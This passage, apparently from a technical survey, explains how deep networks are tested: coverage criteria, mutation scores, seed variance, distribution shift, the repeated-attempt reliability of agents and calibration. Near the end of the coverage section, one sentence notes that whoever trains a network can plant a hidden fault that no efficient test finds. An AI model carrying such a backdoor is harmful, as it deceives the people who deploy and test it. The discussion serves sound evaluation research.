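NC = (neurons that some test activates) / (all neurons).

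For most of the networks tested in DeepXplore, a single random input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. DeepXplore searches for inputs that both activate new neurons and make the networks disagree, because a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same underlying fault.

Pei and colleagues illustrate why random tests are not enough with a hypothetical network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Few random images would contain a red nose. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons, and a test set could reach 100% coverage without including a clown.

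A small example shows how easily this happens. Bollig's network for finding the larger of two numbers had three hidden neurons: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Suppose training had given their outputs the wrong weights, so that the network computed

0.5 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.25 ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂).

The table gives three tests, with an activation threshold of zero.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output | Right answer | Coverage so far |
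|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 3, −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4, 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 11.25 | 9 | 100% |

The first two tests activate every neuron, and the network answers both correctly. The third exposes the fault but activates only a neuron that the first test already covered. A tester who stopped at 100% coverage would never run the third test, and a tool that kept only tests that raise coverage would discard it.

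Sekhon found the same problem in LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Two inputs were enough for 100% neuron coverage, because most inputs activate all of its neurons. Testing revealed many more failures after coverage reached its maximum.

### Finer measures of coverage

Later measures distinguish more finely between activations. One of them, k-multisection coverage, takes the range of each neuron's output on the training data and divides it into k equal sections. The score is the share of all neurons' sections that the tests reach. Suppose each neuron's output in the example ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and k is 10. The first two tests together reach two sections for each neuron, which is 6 of 30, or 20%. The third test reaches two new sections and raises the score to 27%, so a tool guided by this measure would keep the test that exposes the fault.

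Surprise adequacy compares the pattern of activations for a test input with the patterns that the training data produced. One version measures the distance between them, and another estimates how likely the new pattern is, given the old ones. To turn these values into a coverage score, testers divide the range of values into buckets and count how many contain at least one test input. By this measure, a good test set should contain inputs ranging from familiar to very unusual for the network.

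Input distribution coverage is computed from the test inputs alone, without using the network under test. A variational autoencoder, which is a separate network, compresses each input into a short list of features, and the measure counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. If two of the features corresponded to lighting and posture, a test set with people standing by day and crouching at night would lack people crouching by day. The score depends on the features the autoencoder has learned, which may not match the distinctions that matter for safety.

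### Mutation scores

A test can reach a faulty part of a program without revealing the fault. Mutation testing therefore checks whether tests notice faults that someone has planted. The tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate fault. A test set kills a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original. The mutation score is

MS = (mutants killed) / (all mutants).

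One mutant of the braking rule might brake when the time to the pedestrian is 1.5 seconds or less, instead of only when it is less than 1.5. Tests at 1.4 and 1.6 seconds would not kill this mutant, but a test at exactly 1.5 would.

*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool that calculates many of these scores, describes two ways to make mutants of a network. A tool can alter the trained network directly, or it can introduce a fault before training, such as a mistake in the training program. The second way can imitate errors that developers make, but each mutant has to be trained separately. Retraining without a fault can also change some answers, so the tester has to check that a mutant differs from the original by more than retraining alone would explain.

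### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Researchers began to doubt neuron coverage soon after its introduction. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack. This gave them 100 networks, including the originals. They calculated 25 measures for each network, eight of which were coverage measures. The experiment took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

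One measure of robustness, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image can change before its classification might change. Its correlation with neuron coverage was weak and negative, between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation between any coverage measure and robustness was also weak, and appeared on one of the two datasets. Adding the adversarial examples to the test set raised coverage more for some networks than for others, but larger increases were not associated with larger gains in robustness after retraining.

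In the first comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through different networks, so their correlations show that coverage is a poor way to identify robust networks. They are weaker evidence against using coverage to choose tests, because a tester usually has one network and wants to know which set of tests will find more of its faults.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* examines whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. The researchers drew 60 sets of images at each of several sizes and compared each set's coverage with the number of faults it revealed. Because a network may misclassify many images for the same reason, they grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. Across four small image networks and five set sizes, the correlation between neuron coverage and faults ranged from −0.22 to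 0.29, and only two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant.

The same study also measured geometric diversity, which does not involve the network under test at all. A network already trained on other photographs turns each image into a list of features, which the researchers treat as an arrow in space. The score is the squared volume that the arrows span:

G = det(VVᵀ),

where each row of V holds the features of one image. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles span an area of 1 and score 1. At an angle of 30 degrees they score 0.25, and identical arrows score 0. In the same 20 comparisons, the correlation between geometric diversity and faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. That is more consistent than neuron coverage, but still modest, since a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the rankings. With 60 sets per comparison, correlations below about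 0.25 are hard to tell from chance, so neuron coverage may have a slight benefit that the study could not detect.

Another way to judge a coverage measure is to retrain a network on the tests that raise it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended an earlier experiment by Yan and colleagues on four image datasets. They used DeepHunter, a tool that randomly applies nine kinds of change to images, including rotation, blurring and changes in brightness. They retrained some networks on misclassified images that raised coverage, and others on misclassified images that didn't. They found no significant difference between the resulting networks on eleven measures of quality.

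Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with methods that use gradients to find adversarial examples. The gradient methods caused errors significantly more often. But retraining on the examples they produced did not fix the errors DeepHunter found, and tended to reduce accuracy on DeepHunter's images. The same happened when the researchers limited DeepHunter to the kinds of change that gradient methods can also make. A developer therefore has reason to use both types of tool, even if coverage itself adds little.

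Yang and colleagues describe a more direct test by Harel-Canada and colleagues, who modified a gradient-based attack to favour inputs that raise neuron coverage. The modified attack was worse than the original at producing adversarial examples, though it should have been better if coverage helped to find faults.

### The argument for a better criterion

Defenders of coverage reply that these studies tested poor measures. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that the older measures indicate little about the quality of a test set. They blame this on treating each neuron separately and reducing its output to a few states, when the neurons in a layer work together and their outputs vary continuously. They list eight requirements for a good measure. It should describe continuous outputs, the correlations between neurons, and the shape and density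 of each layer's output distribution. It should also be able to use training data, run efficiently on graphics processors, update with little computation as new tests arrive, and have no settings for the user to choose.

Their own measure, Neural Coverage, meets all eight. It calculates how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how much each pair of neurons varies together, averages the absolute values within each layer, and adds up the layers. For a layer with m neurons, the contribution is

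(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov is the covariance of two neurons' outputs, or the variance when i and j are the same.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether Neural Coverage reflects diversity by comparing a real test set of 10,000 small photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 of them. For one network, the real photographs raised neuron coverage by 2.15 percentage points over the training data alone, while the noisy copies raised it by 2.52. Neural Coverage rose by 1.03 for the real photographs and only 0.05 for the copies.

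They then used each measure to guide a search for errors. The search started with 1,000 images, changed them at random and kept those that raised the measure, for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table gives the results for one type of network, ResNet50.

| Guide for the search | Small photographs: errors among images kept | ImageNet: errors among images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
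| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Surprise (likelihood version) | 73 of 93 | 7,246 of 10,000 |
| Neural Coverage | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

Neural Coverage clearly did best in this comparison. The search guided by neuron coverage found fewer errors than random changes did, although a larger share of the images it kept were errors. These totals count misclassified images, thousands of which may share a cause. The guided searches limited how much an image could change in one step, but the published algorithm compares each image only with the one it was directly made from. Altered images can be altered again, so small changes may add up until the original label no longer fits.

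At the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argued that Neural Coverage isn't a coverage criterion at all. Adding tests should never reduce coverage, because the earlier tests have still been run. But suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If two more tests give +5 and −5, the variance falls to

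(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5,

even though the larger set contains all the original tests.

Yuan and colleagues handled this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the tool ignores the other two and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding the other two raises it only to 62.5. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on real networks by shuffling each test set 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was at most 4.22% of the highest on small photographs, but reached 10.42% on ImageNet.

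A 10% effect would not reverse the comparison between real photographs and noisy copies, because those scores differ by a factor of about twenty or more on ImageNet and on two of the three networks for small photographs. But it could matter when a developer compares two similar test sets. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. It is supposed to reflect every layer, but the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined.

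Kim and colleagues also questioned how Yuan and colleagues had ranked test sets to judge the coverage measures. One ranking assumed that ordinary test images are better than adversarially altered images that had not changed the network's answers. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 mutants of a network for small photographs. The ordinary images killed 44 mutants and the altered ones killed 46. The difference is tiny, but it contradicts the assumed order. The altered images lie closer to the point where the network's answer changes, which may make them better at exposing a slightly faulty network.

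This criticism does not invalidate the search for errors. Kim and colleagues call that experiment properly designed and agree that Neural Coverage can be useful for generating tests. They recommend comparing criteria on a varied collection of real faults, but no comprehensive collection exists yet, so researchers have to rely largely on mutants.

### What practitioners use

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and still listed the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Kao and colleagues cite recent interviews in which industry practitioners said that tools for these measures were hard to adopt, that each had its own workflow, and that some techniques had no public code. Ordinary testing on data remains one of the most common ways to check a network.

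In response, Kao and colleagues built ADEPT, a tool that computes neuron coverage, surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, mutation scores and other measures from one command line. It works with models built in Keras, a deep learning library, and stores intermediate results so that users don't repeat slow calculations. ADEPT makes the scores easier to obtain and compare, but it doesn't make them better at predicting faults.

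The measures may be most useful for deciding which images to label. A carmaker can collect far more images than it can pay people to label, and geometric diversity can help select a varied subset without running the detector. This subset is good for finding faults but not for estimating how often the detector will fail, because it doesn't reflect how often each kind of image occurs in use.

A carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier may not have access to the internals or training data that most coverage measures need. The supplier, or someone who tampered with the training, may also have deliberately hidden a fault in the detector. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test will find.

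## Experiments that retrain the network, shift the data or repeat the run

A held-out test scores one trained network, once, on data from the same source as the training data. Researchers investigate what this score doesn't measure by changing one of these conditions and holding the others fixed. They retrain the network with different random choices, test it on data from a different source, or give it the same task many times.

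### Retraining with a different seed

During training, a random number generator usually sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. It may also select units to switch off temporarily, a technique called dropout. The generator starts from a number called the seed. If a developer trains the pedestrian detector twice with different seeds, the two networks will have different weights but usually almost the same held-out accuracy.

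In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those networks behave differently on other data.

The paper illustrates the idea with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at 15% of the population with the first pair and 48% with the second. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on the value of D it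 starts from.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another collection of images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet, changing only the seed and how the new weights were initialised. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points. The altered images are ImageNet photographs with the strongest level of artificial corruption, and ObjectNet contains images of familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

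| Test images | ResNet-50 mean | Standard deviation | BiT mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the standard deviation between copies is s, 95% of the differences between two randomly chosen copies should be smaller than about 2.77s, which is almost 7 points for pixelated images. So if a developer trained two competing designs once each and found a 6-point gap on pixelated images, the seed alone could explain it. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*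 (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another once this variation is counted.

A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not help to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, since the correlation between the two was too weak to distinguish from zero. Copies with the same overall score also made different mistakes. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

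The ResNet-50 copies differed only in the seed, so the training data, the network's design and the held-out score together do not determine how well the network classifies pixelated images. The experiment doesn't show what the better copies do differently. A small spread in results between copies is also weaker evidence than a large one, because changing the seed produces only some of the networks that would score equally well.

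The two medical cases used classifiers built for clinics. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of it on images from four types of camera and tested them on a fifth. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies had about equally accurate confidence scores on the familiar cameras but not on the new one.

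The other classifier identifies skin conditions. Among ten copies, its accuracy on one of the darker skin types varied more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), while the variation on a lighter type could have been chance (p = 0.29). This evidence is weak because the team examined several skin types, and they describe these results as exploratory.

Starting from a large pretrained model does not remove the problem. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model with two billion parameters on 460 hours of recordings. Six runs started from identical weights and differed only in the seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the original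 collection had the highest on Common Voice.

A confidence interval calculated from one run doesn't include the variation between random seeds. In another collection of recordings, the model made the most errors on Black speakers, whose word error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off and found that most of the variation in the gaps between groups remained. The order of the training examples is therefore the most likely cause, though the team did not rule out differences in rounding on the graphics processor. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect in most comparisons but did not remove it.

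A developer might train a network with many random seeds and keep the copy with the highest provable robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether seeds that give unusually high robustness on one test set also do so on another. For handwritten digits, the correlation between robustness on the two sets was at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost dataset it fell as low as 31.1%, so chance probably explains many of the top seeds' scores there.

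### Shortcuts that the data reward

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not once the network is deployed. D'Amour and colleagues describe a study by Winkler and others in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they suspected, so the ink carried information about their judgement that the lesion itself might not. The most accurate network possible on such data would use the ink, but the ink would be missing in a clinic where the network examines patients before a doctor has marked them.

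Here the training data favor the wrong feature, whereas an underspecified procedure favors neither the right feature nor the wrong one. Collecting more marked photographs would only reinforce the use of ink, so the developer needs photographs without it. If the procedure is merely underspecified, however, extra tests or training constraints can pick out a better network without lowering held-out accuracy.

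Retraining the network several times helps to distinguish the two failures. If every copy loses about the same accuracy on unmarked skin, using the ink probably gives a higher score on the training data than ignoring it. If some copies lose far more than others, the data did not determine whether the network would use the ink. The first inference is less certain, because training may produce the same shortcut every time if it is easier to learn, even when a better feature would score just as well.

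Both problems can occur together. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are, and all reached similar held-out scores. They then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Every version had picked up the stereotype to some degree, but the random seed affected how strongly.

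### Rebuilding a test set

New data can lower a network's accuracy even when nobody intends a shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original procedure closely, taking images from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the same labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best network dropped from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

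new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A network that scored 80% on the old images would thus be expected to score about 69% on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Sampling error was too small to explain it, at most about one point either way with 10,000 images. Researchers might also have tuned their networks to the old test images over a decade of use. That should have made recent networks improve less on the new images than on the old ones, but the slope of 1.11 means they improved more. The remaining explanation was that the new images differed from the old ones. When the team built a test set from only the easiest of its candidate photographs, the networks almost regained their original scores.

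This last step is the strongest evidence about the cause, because it changed only which photographs the team chose from one pool. If a carmaker sent out a second team to collect pedestrian images under the same instructions, it might see a similar drop just because that team discarded fewer awkward pictures.

### When accuracy on old and new data rises together

The straight line turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several kinds of shift. They plotted accuracy on a scale that uses the function Φ⁻¹ from randomised smoothing, which stretches the ends so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. On this scale the relationship was

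Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where a and b depend on the shift. For 219 networks on the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For classifiers of satellite images tested on later years, it accounted for 98.4%. If a developer's shift follows such a line, improving ordinary accuracy is a dependable way to improve accuracy on the new data.

This is consistent with the retraining experiments. Recht's team tested networks with original accuracies between 21% and 83%, and a line can fit very well over such a range while leaving small deviations. The retrained copies of ResNet-50 all scored close to 75.9%, so only the deviations were visible. The line can help a developer choose between networks that score 70% and 80%, but not between two that both score 76%.

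Under some shifts, accuracy on the new data does not follow a line when plotted against accuracy on the original data. Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Large differences remained after they averaged ten training runs for each design. Artificially varying the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. They also found irregular results for some kinds of image noise and for one way of dividing a set of wildlife photographs.

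Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data have lower accuracy on shifted data. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the right answer. A model can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which may cause errors when the data change. The researchers proved a lower bound on the resulting error for a linear classifier. Both conditions are common in practice, so a developer shouldn't assume that the two accuracies rise together without testing it.

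### Shifts in large pretrained models

Language models that have read a great deal of text might be expected to cope with shifts more uniformly. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on 128 examples from one dataset, SNLI, and tested it on seven others. These are the accuracies of the largest model in each family, averaged over three runs, where guessing would give 50%:

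| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source of the training examples) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A developer who tested only on SciTail would choose OPT, and one who tested only on PAWS would choose OLMo2.

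A model's results on two shifted test sets may be correlated only because both depend on how good the model is at the original task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during training and predicted its accuracy on each shifted set from its accuracy on the original data. They then checked whether a model that beat its prediction on one set also did so on another at the same point in training. For some pairs of sets it did, and for others it tended to fall below its prediction on the second set. The same pair could show opposite patterns in different models, and larger models were no more regular. The study covers one task and models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so newer models may behave more regularly.

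*OODBench* (2026) also found that large models that process both images and text show a different pattern of failures on shifted images than on difficult but ordinary ones. Different samples of difficult images produced nearly the same pattern, with correlations above 0.9, but the pattern for shifted images had a correlation of −0.65 with the pattern for difficult ones. A developer who collects hard cases from the usual source may therefore learn little about how such a model will handle images from a new source.

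### Why passing some shifts does not certify the next

Suppose the pedestrian detector has passed tests in rain, fog, snow and dusk. Another network could give the same answer on every test image and still miss everyone seen through a cracked windscreen, and the developer couldn't tell from the results which of the two is in the car. Adding images taken through cracked windscreens rules out that network, but another could still pass every test and fail in some other condition.

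D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a mathematical analysis of a simple network with random weights in its first layer. Independently trained copies had the same held-out error, but each was vulnerable to a different shift in the inputs. A small shift of all the inputs, chosen to harm one copy, roughly tripled that copy's error and barely affected another's. The harmful shift depended on the random weights, so nobody could have put it in a test set before training.

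Tests can support a conclusion about new conditions if something links those conditions to the tested ones, such as random sampling. If a developer chose 20 hospitals at random from all those that will use a tumour classifier, and it worked well in every one, then with 95% confidence it would fail in at most 14% of all those hospitals. This figure comes from solving (1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, where q is the fraction of hospitals in which the classifier fails. The next hospital could still be one of the failures, and the calculation doesn't cover a scanner that comes onto the market next year. Developers also rarely choose test conditions at random, and tend to use the datasets that already exist.

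### Succeeding every time

Because language models usually sample their words, one may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. This matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as databases and browsers. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

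pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts, and a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that looks almost perfect to someone who can retry and pick the best result may therefore be unusable for someone who needs every attempt to work.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Every model attempted every task 20 times, and a program checked whether the agent had left the company's records exactly as required.

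| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra passed every attempt on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 was much more likely to solve a task at least once. A business that can check results and retry might prefer Kimi-K3, while one that lets the agent act unsupervised would do better with GPT-6 Astra on the tasks it always passes.

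Scores from single attempts are also unstable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times on each of 108 professional tasks, excluding attempts that failed because of the test equipment. Depending on the agent, results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks. They also cite a study of 60,000 attempts at programming tasks, in which an agent's overall score varied by up to 6 points depending on which single run the researchers used.

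### Why attempts are not independent

Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of the tasks 20 times in a row. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, its average rate, it would have done so on only 0.03% of them. Success rates vary widely between tasks, so a first success suggests that the agent can do the task and that a second success is more likely.

Agents with the same average success rate can therefore have very different values of pass^k. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. Raising the average to the eighth power gives 43%, the lowest pass^8 possible for that average. This is also the chance that an agent with that average completes a job of eight different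 tasks drawn at random, attempting each once.

Failures can also recur when a run is repeated. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task in one category right on all three attempts. Voting over repeated attempts would not help much with such failures. Some may not be the agent's fault, because a wrong answer key also produces the same failure every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

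A slow server or a broken tool can also affect every attempt made the same afternoon, so twenty attempts in one afternoon are weaker evidence than twenty spread over a month. In the business tasks, another language model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time. That makes the test more realistic, but some of the variation then comes from the customer rather than the agent.

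### Repeating and rewording without random sampling

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on airline tasks and general assistant tasks, five times each. To remove one source of variation, they set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so that it always chose the most likely next token. The results still varied. One likely reason is rounding, which can change with the number of requests a server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, which may change everything the agent does afterwards.

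Each task's consistency score was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. Five successes out of five give 1, and four out of five give only 0.36. Consistency was low to moderate for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways. The formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails every attempt also scores 1.

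Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of model releases, but the overall reliability score, which includes robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, improved only slightly. Most of the gain was on the airline tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues had a language model reword each instruction five ways without changing its meaning, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Many models became less accurate, though the newest generally did somewhat better. Rewording caused more difficulty than deliberate tool failures, which most models handled well. The measure may understate the effect of rewording because it divides accuracy on the reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals. An agent that fails ten tasks after rewording but passes ten others it had failed before gets a perfect score.

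## Whether a network's confidence reveals its errors

A detector that sometimes misses pedestrians can still be part of a safe car if its confidence is low whenever it is likely to be wrong. At those times the car can slow down, rely on radar or hand control to the driver. Developers therefore have to test the detector's confidence as well as its detections.

Most classifiers compute confidence by applying softmax to their scores for the possible answers. The results add up to 1, as probabilities do, but training does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

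### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. For every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

A test set is finite, so developers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. Suppose the pedestrian detector gives these results on 1,000 images:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Errors |
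|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 60 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 49 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of images in each bin:

ECE = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.06.

The confidence is therefore off by six percentage points on average. The result depends partly on where the developer draws the boundaries between bins.

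Selective prediction means using a network's answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. If the car uses only answers in the top confidence bin, it sends the other 300 images to the fallback. These include 105 of the 154 errors, but also 195 correct answers. The car still acts on the 49 errors that the network made with high confidence.

A network can have a perfect ECE and still make a dangerous group of errors with high confidence. Suppose the detector has a confidence of 0.95 on every one of 10,000 images and gets 9,500 right, so its ECE is zero. It might be right on 98% of the 9,500 daylight images but only 38% of the 500 night images, which gives the same total. A fallback triggered by low confidence would never take over at night. As with conformal prediction, the developer has to check each important group separately.

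Because the confidence in this example never varies, it also can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

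### Temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the accurate networks of the time were much too confident. A ResNet with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on small photographs in 100 classes, while an older, less accurate network had 4.9%. They attributed this to training, which can still lower the loss by raising confidence after a large network classifies almost every training image correctly. In one run, the network's probabilities got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

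Dividing the network's scores by a single number, the temperature T, corrected most of the overconfidence. The developer first trains the network and freezes its weights, then runs it on labelled images kept back from training. All its scores are divided by T before softmax is applied, and the developer picks the T that maximizes the average log probability of the correct answers. If the scores for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" are 4 and 1, the confidence is 0.95 with T = 1 and 0.82 with T = 2, but the answer is still "pedestrian". For the ResNet, this procedure reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

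When a network has only two possible answers, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the images by confidence, so it doesn't make errors easier to pick out. It does give the developer a better estimate of the error rate at each confidence threshold.

Deep ensembles can reveal uncertainty that a single network's confidence does not, because they add information from other networks. The method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The developer trains several networks, five by default, on the same data but with different random seeds. Each network processes the new image, and the system averages their probabilities. If all five give "pedestrian" a probability of about 0.95, so does the ensemble. If they give 0.99, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, the average is only 0.60, although the first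 network alone would have given 0.99.

An ensemble uses the variation between training runs, which was a nuisance in the retraining experiments, as a warning signal. But it needs about five times the computation, in training and in the car. Like differential testing, it also misses mistakes that all the networks share.

### Calibration on shifted data

Developers usually choose the temperature on images from the same source as the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether the correction still works when images differ from the training data. They distorted two image collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE across these distorted sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

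| Images | Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ten classes | Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| | Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| | Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Single network | 10.2% | 16.4% |
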